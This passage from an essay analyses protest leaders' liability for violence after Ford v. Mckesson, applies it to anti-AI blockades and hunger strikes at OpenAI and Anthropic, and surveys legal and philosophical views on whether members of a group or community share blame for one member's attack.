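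The judge decided that Mckesson had not led the protest and so owed Ford no duty. He also found no connection between an instruction to enter the road and a piece of concrete thrown at some other time. He held that after *Counterman* the First Amendment did not allow liability for negligence in a case like this.

### Leadership, breach and cause

On 19 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit reversed that judgment by two votes to one. Jones, writing for the majority, said it was time for a jury to hear the case.

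She found plenty of evidence that Mckesson was a leader. He had testified that he was "part of" a group of "incredible leaders who were planning things" connected with the protest, and he had publicised it to more than 250,000 Twitter followers. Ford had seen the crowd following him. When Mckesson later sued the city over the arrests, his lawyers cited his "leadership" as a reason to let him represent the other protesters.

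Judge Carolyn King, dissenting, found these points weak. Mckesson had explained, in testimony the majority replaced with an ellipsis, that there was no planning group, only hundreds of local people helping in different ways. They had invited him, so he was a guest. In her view, retweeting an event's details doesn't make someone its organiser, any more than it would for a church rummage sale. The lawsuit's reference to leadership concerned his standing in the movement and his commitment to the case. Ford said that Mckesson had directed people with his "body language", but when asked what this meant, Ford remembered no signals, only that a crowd was following him.

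King seems right about who organised the protest, but the majority has a reasonable point about what happened at the roadside. Ford eventually testified that he heard Mckesson tell people to come out into the road, and jurors normally decide whether to believe a witness who changes his story. Even if they believed Ford, though, they would know only that Mckesson gave one instruction, whereas the Louisiana Supreme Court had recognised a duty on the assumption that he was in charge all day and all night.

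On breach, Jones reasoned that blocking a highway is illegal, that the police were bound to clear it and that a violent confrontation was foreseeable. She added that Mckesson knew the danger because he had been at other protests where people blocked roads and injured officers. She also relied on a television interview in which, she said, he had refused to condemn violence. King objected that the police decide how to respond to a protest. If their response helps establish the leader's liability, officials can make it riskier to protest against them.

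The judges disagreed most about causation. Jones cited Louisiana cases under which it is enough that the defendant's actions "had something to do with the injury". In her view, leading people onto the road provoked the confrontation in which somebody hurt Ford. King replied that Ford's own lawyers had said the crowd was throwing things at officers "all day" before Mckesson led anyone into the road. Ford had also described "agitators" urging people back into the road, and he was arresting one of them when the rock hit him. The crowd might well have blocked the road without Mckesson.

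There was also no evidence that the thrower was a protester. King thought this opened the way to a "heckler's veto", in which hostile people silence a speaker by threatening trouble, because anyone who wanted to ruin a protest leader could throw a rock from the edge of the crowd. Jones thought this very unlikely, because a leader would be liable only for people whose actions he had organised and directed. But that limit does little to protect Mckesson if Ford can go to trial without showing that the thrower was one of those people.

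The majority discussed the First Amendment only briefly. Jones considered the court bound by its 2023 decision and said that *Counterman* concerned criminal threats. In any case, she said, a jury could find that Mckesson intended disorder, since blocking a road is disorder. King answered that Ford was not suing over the blocked road, so the relevant question was whether Mckesson had intended somebody to throw things.

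### Protest or trespass

Mckesson asked all the Fifth Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, and on 30 July 2026 they refused by ten votes to six. In *Ford v. Mckesson* (2026), two conservative judges agree in their opinions that the First Amendment must protect every cause equally, but disagree about what follows from that principle.

Judge James Ho, who voted with the majority, relied on a sentence he had written in 2020: "The First Amendment protects protest, not trespass." He said he would apply the same principle to pro-police demonstrators who blocked a highway, and that Ford had enough evidence for a jury to treat the case as one of trespass.

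Judge Don Willett, writing for the six, did not deny that a state can punish people for blocking a road. He accused the majority of reaching liability for the rock by making four substitutions:

- An alleged instruction to block traffic replaced an instruction to assault an officer.
- Prominence in a national movement replaced command of a particular crowd.
- Being near the attack replaced causing it.
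- The foreseeability of violence replaced an intention that it should happen.

Willett's complaints about prominence and nearness are mainly about evidence. A judge could accept all of Ford's legal theory and still rule for Mckesson because the record does not show that Mckesson commanded the crowd or caused the throw. His other two complaints are about principle. In Willett's view, even a leader who undeniably planned and personally led a blockade would have a defence unless he also authorised, directed, approved or intentionally incited the violence. King's warning about the police response is also an argument of principle, but her analysis of the testimony and the video is about evidence.

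Ho's sentence shows that Mckesson could be fined for standing in the road, but leaves open whether he should also pay for a stranger's assault. The best argument that he should comes from tort law. In many states, a bar that illegally serves a visibly drunk customer may have to compensate the person he goes on to hurt. The bar did not want anyone hurt, but it broke the law in a way that made the injury more likely. By this reasoning, someone who illegally leads a crowd into traffic should be treated no better than the bar. *Claiborne* can be read to allow a similar claim, since the Court said the merchants could recover losses caused by unlawful conduct.

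Willett replied that people have a constitutional right to protest but not to run a bar. He argued that if protest leaders have to pay damages for crimes they did not intend, people will avoid lawful protests too, because they can't know beforehand who will turn up. He gave the example of a march that Martin Luther King led in Memphis in March 1968 in support of striking sanitation workers. Some participants broke windows, the police intervened and violence followed. Willett thought the majority's theory would have allowed an injured officer or shopkeeper to sue King.

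He also pointed out that the *Brandenburg* test protects someone who openly defends violence, while under the majority's rule a person who calls for a peaceful road block may have to pay for an assault. This is less strange than it sounds, because telling people to walk into the road now is a call for immediate lawbreaking, which *Brandenburg* allows states to punish. But the contrast shows how much the majority's result depends on negligence. Willett's position is also easier to reconcile with *Claiborne*, since Charles Evers escaped liability despite much harsher words than Mckesson's alleged instruction.

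On 20 November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union, which helps to represent Mckesson, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the ruling (ACLU, 2026). It asked the Court to decide whether holding organisers liable for a third party's unlawful acts because they "negligently organized" a protest violates the First Amendment. The Court had announced no decision on the petition by early December. Mckesson's arguments about the evidence may be stronger, but his lawyers probably ask about the principle because the Court seldom takes a case merely to correct a lower court's reading of the evidence.

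Even the Fifth Circuit requires proof that the defendant led the protest, so Mckesson somewhat overstated the risk when he said in the ACLU's announcement that without the Court's help "anyone could be sued for what someone else does at a protest". G.S. Hans, in Balls and Strikes' *The Fifth Circuit’s Dangerous Obsession with DeRay Mckesson* (2026), accuses the judges of punishing protest leaders for using their First Amendment rights. The judges have only ordered a trial, which Mckesson might win, but many people would consider his ten years as a defendant a form of punishment.

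For now, the Fifth Circuit's reading of the First Amendment binds federal trial courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. The negligence duty comes from Louisiana law, so courts in other states would have to decide whether to recognise a similar one.

### Blocking an AI company's doors

Stop AI has carried out the kind of protest this rule would apply to. One of its announcements lists three blockades outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices in autumn 2024. Two were at an entrance, and in the other, on 12 September, protesters blocked the road, as the crowd did in Baton Rouge.

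On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* says that the police offered to let them continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

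One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher and a lead organiser of the group. She planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman to give evidence about the dangers of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena. A jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She went to jail in August 2026. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) reports that she was sentenced to 14 days and was expected to serve seven. According to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI.

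In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on the EA Forum, Stop AI's members wrote that if they won with the necessity defence, they might be able to block AI offices "to our heart's content". That was never likely, because an acquittal at trial does not bind other courts and would not have stopped OpenAI from suing.

Kaufmyn was punished only for what she and the others did themselves. Negligence would matter if somebody else had turned violent. Suppose Stop AI blocks the same door again, an employee tries to climb over the seated protesters, and a stranger watching pushes him down the steps. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the employee could probably take the leaders to trial because they chose an unlawful blockade, they could foresee that people would try to get past it, and without it he would have walked in. Under Willett's reasoning, the employee could sue the stranger, but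 he could sue the leaders only if they had wanted, ordered or approved the push.

A San Francisco court would not be bound by either. California law generally makes people responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of care, so the leaders couldn't simply rely on the rule that nobody has to control strangers. They would do better to argue that nothing like this had happened before. Protesters who sit quietly in front of a door are much less dangerous than a crowd that is already throwing bottles, and the police response to the February 2025 blockade amounted to a few citations and a cut chain. Jones treated Mckesson's experience of violent protests as evidence that he knew the risk. By the same reasoning, a group whose blockades have been calm is safer in court, and a single injury, even one caused by an outsider, would make its next blockade harder to defend.

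Stop AI's leaders also know more than they did in 2024. A lawyer for an injured guard would certainly mention the scare over Sam Kirchner and the April 2026 attack, although neither happened at a blockade. The organisers would need to show that they had responded, for example by appointing stewards.

It might also be hard to establish who the leaders were. Goldman reports that Stop AI says it removed co-founder Guido Reichstadter in 2025. Yet he spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF called him the best-known activist currently affiliated with the group. A jury would have to decide whether he was a leader or a guest, as a jury may have to do with Mckesson.

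A chained door is dangerous even if nobody turns violent. If a fire had started inside and the chain had delayed someone's escape, the protesters would have had to answer for a danger they created themselves. The injury would not have depended on a stranger's free act, so neither Willett's argument nor King's would have helped them much.

Other protesters have taken similar risks. In August 2026 students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours, and police removed 13 of them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading.

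Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists some of the demands, including that Anthropic stop developing AI that improves itself and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (TechSpot, 2026) reports eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike if met. The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

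A hunger striker who blocks nobody's way breaks no law and endangers no one else. Jones wrote that a protest leader in Louisiana is liable only if he encourages others to break the law. So even under the Fifth Circuit's rule, Callender would face little risk of liability if a supporter attacked an Anthropic employee, although such an attack is conceivable, particularly if Callender were to die.

### Is it wrong to create the occasion?

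A protest leader may be safe from a lawsuit and still have done something wrong. Kaufmyn's group invites people, including some the organisers don't know, to a place where tempers may rise. If one of those strangers hurts someone, was it wrong to invite the crowd?

In 1963, eight clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, criticised Martin Luther King's demonstrations for leading to violence. King replied in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that this was like condemning a man for being robbed because he had money on him. His reply is sound when the violence comes from people who oppose the cause, because if their threats could make a protest wrong, they could decide who may protest.

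This argument is weaker when the violence comes from the protesters' own side, because the person hurt may be a guard or police officer who never agreed to take part. Even then, the mere possibility of violence does not make the event wrong. Football matches and victory parades sometimes end in fights, and we do not think it wrong to hold them. Whether an event is wrong depends on how likely the violence is, who would suffer it and how much the organiser could have done to prevent it.

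This looks like Hand's formula with moral value in place of dollars, and it can lead an AI protester badly wrong. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone can put eight billion lives on one side of the calculation. If she thinks a blockade lowers the chance of extinction by even a tiny fraction, then by this calculation she should accept almost any risk to the guard at the door, and she could equally be justified in burning the building down.

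One reply is that the fraction is probably zero, because OpenAI's staff can work from home for an afternoon and blocking a door might as easily set the public against the protesters. But a better-planned action might have some effect, so this reply is incomplete. The guard also has a claim not to be put in danger for a plan he has not accepted. Organisers may ask their own volunteers to risk arrest or a beating, but they are not entitled to make that choice for the guard.

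The problem is harder for campaigns that depend on confrontation. In Birmingham, for example, King meant to create enough tension to force the city to negotiate, and he expected the police to behave badly. But his volunteers signed pledges of non-violence, many of them trained for it, and they took the blows themselves. A leader who hopes her followers will provoke a fight, because fights get on television, is using the people who will be hurt, and she is to blame even if she never mentions violence.

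In Memphis, King lost control of a march that other people had largely prepared. Few would blame him for the broken windows, but he still treated them as his concern. He returned to the city to lead a second march, taking more care over its discipline, but was killed before it took place. His example suggests that a leader can be blameless for the violence at one protest and still have a duty to organise the next one differently.

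If the crowd in Baton Rouge had been throwing things at the police all day, that would be Mckesson's most helpful evidence in court, because an instruction to enter the road then probably did not cause someone to throw the rock. Morally, the same evidence would count against a leader, because leading a crowd towards police officers after watching it throw bottles at them is a much worse risk than leading a calm one. Mckesson denies that he led anybody, and he may be telling the truth. Whoever was leading should have stopped when the bottles started, told people to go home and, if they would not listen, visibly left the front of the march.

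## Whether membership alone carries blame

The legal claims discussed so far all depend on something a person did, such as urging a crime, helping with it or leading a crowd carelessly. Most members of an open community have only joined, read some posts and perhaps argued a little. But some laws punish people for belonging to a group, and some philosophers think that belonging can carry moral blame.

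### A Communist and a student club

In 1954 the FBI arrested Junius Scales, a member of the Communist Party. The Smith Act made it a felony to belong to an organisation that one knew advocated overthrowing the American government by force. A jury convicted him, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four in *Scales v. United States* (1961). Scales served 15 months of a six-year sentence before President Kennedy commuted it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Scales v. United States*.

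Scales lost, but the decision narrowed the crime a great deal. Justice Harlan wrote that "guilt is personal", so the state may punish a member for a group's crimes only if he is substantially connected with them. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the member:

- was active, and not a "nominal, passive, inactive or purely technical" member;
- knew that the party advocated violent overthrow;
- specifically intended to bring it about as soon as circumstances allowed.

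Harlan accepted that merely joining a group gives it some moral encouragement, since its leaders know that others believe in what they are doing. But a member, unlike a conspirator, may approve of a crime without committing himself to help carry it out. Somebody who had joined for the party's lawful aims might be "foolish, deluded, or perhaps merely optimistic", but was not a criminal. On the same day the Court reversed the conviction of another Communist, John Noto, because there was too little evidence that the party was calling for violent action.

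A similar prosecution would be even harder today. Scales's party allegedly wanted a revolution when the time was right, and since *Brandenburg* the First Amendment has protected calls for violence at some indefinite future time.

The Court went further in *Healy v. James* (1972). In 1969 students at a state college in Connecticut asked to form a chapter of Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing movement whose chapters had been involved in unrest on other campuses. A committee asked whether they could imagine interrupting a class. "Impossible for me to say," one student answered. The committee approved the chapter by six votes to two, but the college president refused because the national movement's philosophy included disruption and violence. When the students met in the campus coffee shop to discuss their next steps, two deans brought them an order to stop.

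The justices held that the college could not reject the students merely for their link to the national movement. To penalise people for an association, a government must show that they knowingly joined a group with unlawful aims and specifically intended to further those aims. But the Court sent the case back to the lower courts, because the college could still refuse a group that would not agree to follow reasonable rules of conduct.

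Ten years later the Court applied the same principle to damages in *Claiborne*, the Mississippi boycott case. PauseAI has no unlawful aims, so an American court could not hold anyone liable merely for belonging to it, however active they were. Stop AI, however, plans illegal blockades. A member who joined to help with the blockades could be liable for them, but that would not make them liable for an arson the group never intended.

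### Banned organisations in Britain

British law requires much less. Under section 11 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000*, anyone who belongs to a proscribed organisation, or professes to, can go to prison for up to 14 years. A proscribed organisation is one that the home secretary has banned, with Parliament's approval, because she believes it is concerned in terrorism. Prosecutors need not show that the member knew of any planned violence or wanted it. A member has a defence if he joined before the ban and has taken no part in the group's activities since.

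The Act also punishes people who are not members. It is a crime to invite support for a banned group, or to express a supportive opinion while reckless about whether listeners will be encouraged to support it. Anyone who carries a sign in public that raises reasonable suspicion of support for the group can go to prison for six months.

The government used this power in 2025 against Palestine Action, which campaigned mainly against Elbit Systems UK, a subsidiary of an Israeli arms company. The group's activists broke into buildings and smashed equipment. On 20 June, three of them entered an air force base and damaged two military planes with spray paint. The home secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed the same day that she would ban the group, and the ban took effect on 5 July.

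Huda Ammori, who co-founded the group, challenged the ban. Three High Court judges found it unlawful in February 2026, but five appeal judges reversed their decision in June. The Court of Appeal's *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) describes a covert organisation that worked through cells of trusted people and advised them on using sledgehammers. The appeal judges thought the group's campaign was becoming more serious and that the home secretary was best placed to assess the risk. They accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people afraid of seeming to support the group, but held that the danger outweighed it.

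The UK Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal over the Palestine Action ban on 4 and 5 November and reserved judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). It had not ruled by early December. Her lawyers said the authorities had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The government's lawyers replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody means to endanger life. The court also heard that police had arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban. On the first day of the hearing, police arrested another 27 outside the building on suspicion of displaying support. The Jewish Chronicle reported at the time of the June ruling that more than 700 prosecutions of supporters were due to go ahead after it.

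Ammori's figure is a weaker argument than it looks, because the 382 milder attacks don't make the three serious ones less serious. The number of arrests, however, is evidence against the ban. The law was aimed at secret cells but has mostly affected people holding placards, because police can identify them more easily.

An open chat server would be at the opposite extreme, since anyone who joins can see its whole membership. If a home secretary banned the group behind such a server, a silent account holder who had joined before the ban could rely on the defence, but someone who joined the next day could not. Groups that do nothing violent have little reason to expect a ban. Even so, the example is a reason not to treat legal guilt as a guide to moral guilt, because a person who joined Palestine Action in 2023 and never did anything for it was morally no worse on 5 July 2025 than the day before.

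### Responsible only for oneself

Suppose a member of a campaign server sets fire to an AI executive's house, and three other members neither knew of the plan nor helped with it.

- *Ann* opened an account a year ago. She reads the news channel and has never posted.
- *Ben* posts every day and jokes about violence. Last month he wrote that the executive's house "would look better on fire", and several people replied with laughing faces.
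- *Clare* is a volunteer organiser. She runs a local group, welcomes newcomers and has seen some of Ben's jokes.

The British philosopher H. D. Lewis would have said that none of them is to blame for the fire. His *Collective Responsibility* (1948) opens with the principle he considered especially certain, that nobody is morally responsible for what somebody else does. He thought it barbarous to blame people for what others in their group had done. In his view, a person is guilty only of his own conduct, and only if he believed it to be wrong.

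The last part is hard to accept, because it would mean that an arsonist who sincerely believes he is saving humanity is guilty of nothing, and neither is Ben if he thinks his jokes are harmless. But one can drop that part and keep the rest of Lewis's view.

D. E. Cooper's *Collective Responsibility* (1968) raises a different objection. People who blame a group often cannot name the individuals they mean, and Cooper argued that a list of names would not mean the same thing anyway. A schoolmaster who says that the Third Form is responsible for his grey hair may be thinking of Johnny, Mike and Charlie, but on Cooper's view his statement does not mean that those three are responsible. Cooper may be right, but his point does little to weaken Ann's case. If blaming the Third Form is not the same as blaming each pupil, a quiet boy in the form may be blameless even though the form is not.

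Under Lewis's principle, therefore, none of the three is to blame for the arsonist's act. Ben is still answerable for his jokes, and Clare for what she did about them. The principle doesn't settle whether Ben's jokes are a small wrong in themselves or a contribution to the fire.

In a paper he gave in 1968, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four forms of collective responsibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* also describes.

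| Form | Example | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| The group pays for one member's wrong, though the others are not at fault | Medieval English villagers had to answer for a neighbour's crimes | Every member pays towards a new house |
| Many people share a fault, but only one person's fault does harm | Many guests drive home drunk, and one of them kills somebody | Many members joke about arson, and the jokes of one of them move a reader to act |
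| Everyone's fault contributes to the harm | Bathers watch a man drown, and none of them tries to help | Several members see a serious threat, and none of them reports it |
| The group is at fault, though no single member is | One gunman robs a carful of train passengers who could have overpowered him together | Nobody is obliged to confront the angriest members alone, but together people could have done so |

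Feinberg thought the first arrangement made sense only among people with strong ties who could keep watch on one another, and in places without a proper police force. Ann does not know the other members' names and could not have watched them. The first arrangement therefore gives no reason to hold her liable, and she has no fault of the kind the second or third requires.

Ben fits the second form well. He took the same risk as everyone else who made such jokes, and whether anybody acted on them was a matter of luck. The weakness of this form is that most people would blame a drunk driver who killed somebody more than one who got home safely. Feinberg answered, roughly, that we have practical reasons to punish harm more heavily, but that the drivers' characters may be equally bad. On that view, Ben should feel no better about his jokes if the arsonist turns out never to have read them.

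Clare would fit the third form only if she had seen something more alarming than Ben's jokes and kept it to herself. The fourth form concerns blame for the group as a whole and is no reason to blame any of the three.

### Staying in a group one could leave

The political theorist Hannah Arendt replied to Feinberg's paper in *Collective Responsibility* (1987). She agreed with him that there is no vicarious guilt, and argued that white liberals who confessed to collective guilt over racism were confusing guilt with responsibility. In her view, a person is guilty only for what he himself has done. "Where all are guilty, nobody is," she wrote, because a guilty person can then hide among the innocent.

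Arendt thought that people could be responsible for things they had not done, but only if they belonged to a group "which no voluntary act of mine can dissolve". Her main example was a nation. A German born in 1950 did nothing under Hitler, but he may have to help pay reparations because he belongs to a political community that acted in its members' name. She contrasted such groups with a business partnership, which a partner can end when he likes.

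A chat server is clearly like a partnership, since Ann could leave in a few seconds. On Arendt's account, neither she nor Ben nor Clare is collectively responsible for the fire. Arendt's reasoning also applies to voluntary communities that are hard to leave, because the difficulty of leaving is only part of it. A person who found her job, her flatmates and most of her friends through effective altruism may find it harder to leave than to change her citizenship. But her flatmates don't govern her or make promises on her behalf, so she doesn't inherit responsibility for their actions as a citizen does for her country's.

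For the American philosopher Howard McGary, being able to leave a group may count against a member who stays. In *Morality and collective liability* (1986), he was dissatisfied with Feinberg's conclusion that white Americans as a group were not liable for racial discrimination. He argued that people who do not dissociate themselves from a group's faulty practice can be liable for it even if they never take part, provided they had at least a reasonable chance to find out about it and reject it. It would be unfair to blame a sharecropper who would have risked his life by objecting, but a comfortable professional has less excuse.

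Arendt's and McGary's views are compatible because Arendt was mainly concerned with how people inherit responsibility for deeds they could not have prevented, while McGary was concerned with wrongs that people go on tolerating. Ann can't use Arendt's argument to excuse herself if she knows that members of the server regularly cheer for arson and stays anyway.

McGary's argument is about practices, so it does not apply to a server where one member commits a single arson. It does apply if jokes like Ben's are normal there. Ann is then slightly at fault if she has noticed the jokes and does nothing, but not if she only opens the server twice a year to check the date of a protest. Clare is more at fault, because she knows about the jokes and newcomers learn from her what the group will accept. Ben takes part in the practice, so he has done more than fail to reject it.

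The trouble with McGary's argument is that leaving may make things worse. If everyone who dislikes Ben's jokes closes their account, only people who enjoy them will remain, and a troubled newcomer will hear nobody disagree. A member who stays and objects dissociates herself from the jokes better than one who leaves silently. Ann could write "this isn't funny", or tell a moderator if she doesn't want an argument. She doesn't have to post a statement about every stupid remark, for the same reason that a group need not disavow every stranger's crime.

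### Sharing an attitude

Larry May, in his book *Sharing Responsibility* (1992), offered an explanation of what exactly Ben's jokes have to do with the fire. May was writing about racist violence. He argued roughly as follows:

1. People who hold and express racist attitudes create a climate in which racist violence is more likely.
2. Creating that climate is a kind of joint venture, and everyone who joins in takes a risk with other people's safety.
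3. People who take such a risk together share responsibility for the harm when it happens, even if only one of them strikes the blow.

On a campaign server, the dangerous attitude is the belief that attacking AI developers would be acceptable or admirable. Fearing AI does not imply this belief, since a person can be terrified of AI and still think violence would be wrong. Critics who use an argument like May's against everybody worried about extinction are therefore focusing on the wrong attitude.

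On this view, Ben shares responsibility if the jokes made violence seem more normal, and so, to a lesser degree, do the people who replied with laughing faces. Ann does not, unless she privately approves of arson. On May's argument, even that might count against her, since he thought that people who share the attitude often just have not yet had occasion to act on it. This goes too far, because although private approval reflects badly on her, a thought she never expressed cannot have influenced anyone else on the server. Clare does not share the attitude, but she helped to spread it if she laughed along to seem friendly.

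The second step is the most doubtful, because it is hard to show that a particular climate moved a particular attacker. An arsonist may have come to the server with his mind made up. For example, there is no public evidence that other members' posts on PauseAI's server encouraged the accused in the April attack. May could reply that drunk drivers act wrongly even if they hit nobody. That is a good reason to blame Ben for running a risk, but May would have to give up the claim that he is partly responsible for this fire. Supporting that claim would take evidence that the arsonist had read the jokes, and preferably that he had mentioned them.

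### Taking part

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), based accountability on what people do together rather than on what they feel. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and the city would have burned just as badly without any one crew. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would be accountable for the firestorm. Kutz concluded that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong others do, or a harm they cause, is accountable for what they do, whether or not his own part changed the outcome.

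The legal philosopher John Gardner and others have objected that people are complicit only if they make some causal contribution. The objection has some force, since a man who turns up to help with a murder after the victim has died meant to take part but has not killed anyone. Kutz could accept that this man is less to blame but still hold that the thousandth bomber is in a different position.

For the three members, the more important difficulty is what counts as the joint activity. Clare and the arsonist both wanted to stop AI companies from building dangerous systems. If that was the joint activity, she took part in it far more than he did, and Kutz's principle seems to make her accountable for the fire. If the joint activity was a campaign of petitions and marches, the arsonist wasn't taking part in it when he set the fire.

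People who share a goal are not thereby acting together, any more than two strangers who want to catch the same train. Clare recruited people for marches and would not have recognised the arson as part of what she was organising. If she had agreed to a blockade that included chaining the doors, she would be accountable for the locked doors even if she had only brought food. Kutz's principle resembles the law of conspiracy, but it is narrower than the Pinkerton rule because foreseeing someone's crime is not the same as taking part in it.

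Ann's account adds one to the server's member count, but she is not taking part in anything. Ben has not taken part in the arson either, even if he encouraged it, so Kutz's principle hardly applies to his jokes. May's argument better explains why Ben is at fault.

### Gaining from extremists

Another argument holds that moderate campaigners who have never joked about violence share the blame for an attack because they benefit from it. On this view, an arsonist makes people who only want a treaty seem reasonable, so they gain support at his victim's expense. Sociologists call the extreme part of a movement its radical flank and have tried to measure whether it helps or hurts the moderates.

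In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each experiment, participants read the same description of a moderate group. They also read about another group in the same movement, and the researchers varied whether it had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics such as violence or destroying property. Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, but radical aims alone did not. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

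Markus Ostarek and three colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory in a 2024 study. They used surveys of 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Because there was no comparison group that missed the news, something else may have caused part of this small rise. Blocking a motorway is also very different from trying to burn somebody's house.

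Other evidence suggests the opposite. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza were already running a survey when riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016. In a 2019 paper, they compared people interviewed before and after the riots and found that support for the 15-M movement, a Spanish anti-austerity movement, was about 12 percentage points lower afterwards. Support fell most among weak supporters. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its protesters used extreme tactics.

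In a 2020 study of black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, which may have decided the presidential election. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found in 2015 that a simultaneous armed struggle had no consistent effect on the success of nonviolent campaigns to topple governments or win independence, although it tended to reduce the number of people taking part.

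These results are compatible because an extreme act can make the whole movement less popular while making one moderate group inside it look better. The moderate group benefits only if the public can tell it apart from the people behind the act, as participants in Simpson's experiments could because they read separate descriptions. People who thought the accused in the April attack was a PauseAI activist had no reason to think better of PauseAI, so the attack may well have hurt the group. The claim that moderate AI campaigners gained from it is a guess and is probably wrong.

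Even if members did gain, that would not make them blameworthy. If an arsonist burns down a bakery, the baker across the road will sell more bread, but she has done nothing wrong by opening her shop the next morning. If she knew her extra sales came from the fire, it would be decent of her to help her rival, and she might even owe it to him. She would be partly to blame only if she had encouraged the arsonist or kept quiet about his plans because she hoped to profit.

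Moderates can also use other people's violence as a threat. Suppose Clare tells a minister that if he doesn't talk to her group, he will have to deal with people who burn houses. She may mean this as a prediction, but she is using the arsonist's threat to get what she wants, and if it works, the next arsonist will be able to see that. PauseAI's remark that people would become more desperate without peaceful movements is not such a threat, though it would come close to one if somebody used it to demand concessions. Clare can press the minister just as hard by telling him why she thinks AI is dangerous.

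The experiments may also tempt organisers to tolerate extremists. An organiser who has read that a radical flank helps moderates might decide that Ben is useful and leave him alone. She would then be to blame for more than sharing a server with him, because she would be accepting a risk to other people's lives in exchange for a slightly better reputation.

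## Whether an open community can itself be blamed

People who blame a community for an attack rarely name anyone in it. They blame "PauseAI", "the server" or, like Sriram Krishnan after the April attack, "the doomers". This may just be shorthand for blaming certain people, in which case we need to ask what each of them did. But some philosophers think a group can be at fault in its own right, even if nobody in it did anything seriously wrong.

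Philosophers writing about group responsibility often cite the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company had been sloppy at every level, but no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the deaths. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) would close this gap by blaming the company. He accepts that the gap alone doesn't justify this. If a crowd stampedes in a freak accident and nobody was careless, nobody is to blame, and the sinking might have been like that. List therefore has to show that a company can do wrong.

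### What a group needs before anyone can blame it

In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), the American philosopher Peter French distinguished aggregates from conglomerates. An aggregate, such as a lynch mob, is just the people in it, so different people would have made a different mob. A conglomerate, such as a company, can replace every employee and director and remain the same company. It also has an internal decision structure, made up of posts with different powers and rules about which decisions count as the company's own. An agreement among the directors is the company's decision if they vote for it at a properly called meeting, but not if they reach it in a pub.

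French also pointed out that some descriptions fit only groups; an individual can't disband, for example. But this doesn't show that groups can make choices, since only a hashtag or a topic can trend, and nobody thinks that a hashtag makes choices. Critics have added that French's two kinds of group differ only in degree, because a mob may have ringleaders and a company may be disorganized.

List and Philip Pettit offered a more useful test in *Group Agency* (2011). They asked when any agent, human or not, is fit to be held responsible, and gave three conditions:

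1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do right or wrong.
2. It can judge the options, which takes both some grasp of right and wrong and access to the relevant facts.
3. It controls the outcome, so that what happens depends on what it chooses.

A two-year-old fails the second condition, and a man whose arm somebody else is forcing fails the third.

List argues that a group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. This is his answer to the objection that a group has no mind apart from its members' minds and so cannot judge anything. His example is a court of three judges, but the same thing could happen to three moderators. Suppose their rule is that a user who has posted something ugly may stay only if he has apologised, his post was ambiguous and he has had no earlier warning, and they decide each question by majority vote before applying the rule. If each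 moderator thinks that a different one of the three conditions is unmet, each thinks the user should go, but every condition passes by two votes to one and he stays.

| | Has he apologised? | Was the post ambiguous? | Is this his first offence? | May he stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moderator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second moderator | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third moderator | No | Yes | Yes | No |
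| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

All three moderators of a community may think a member should be removed, yet the team may decide to keep him. If he attacks somebody a month later, each moderator can truthfully say that she thought he should leave. List would say that the team made the decision and is answerable for it.

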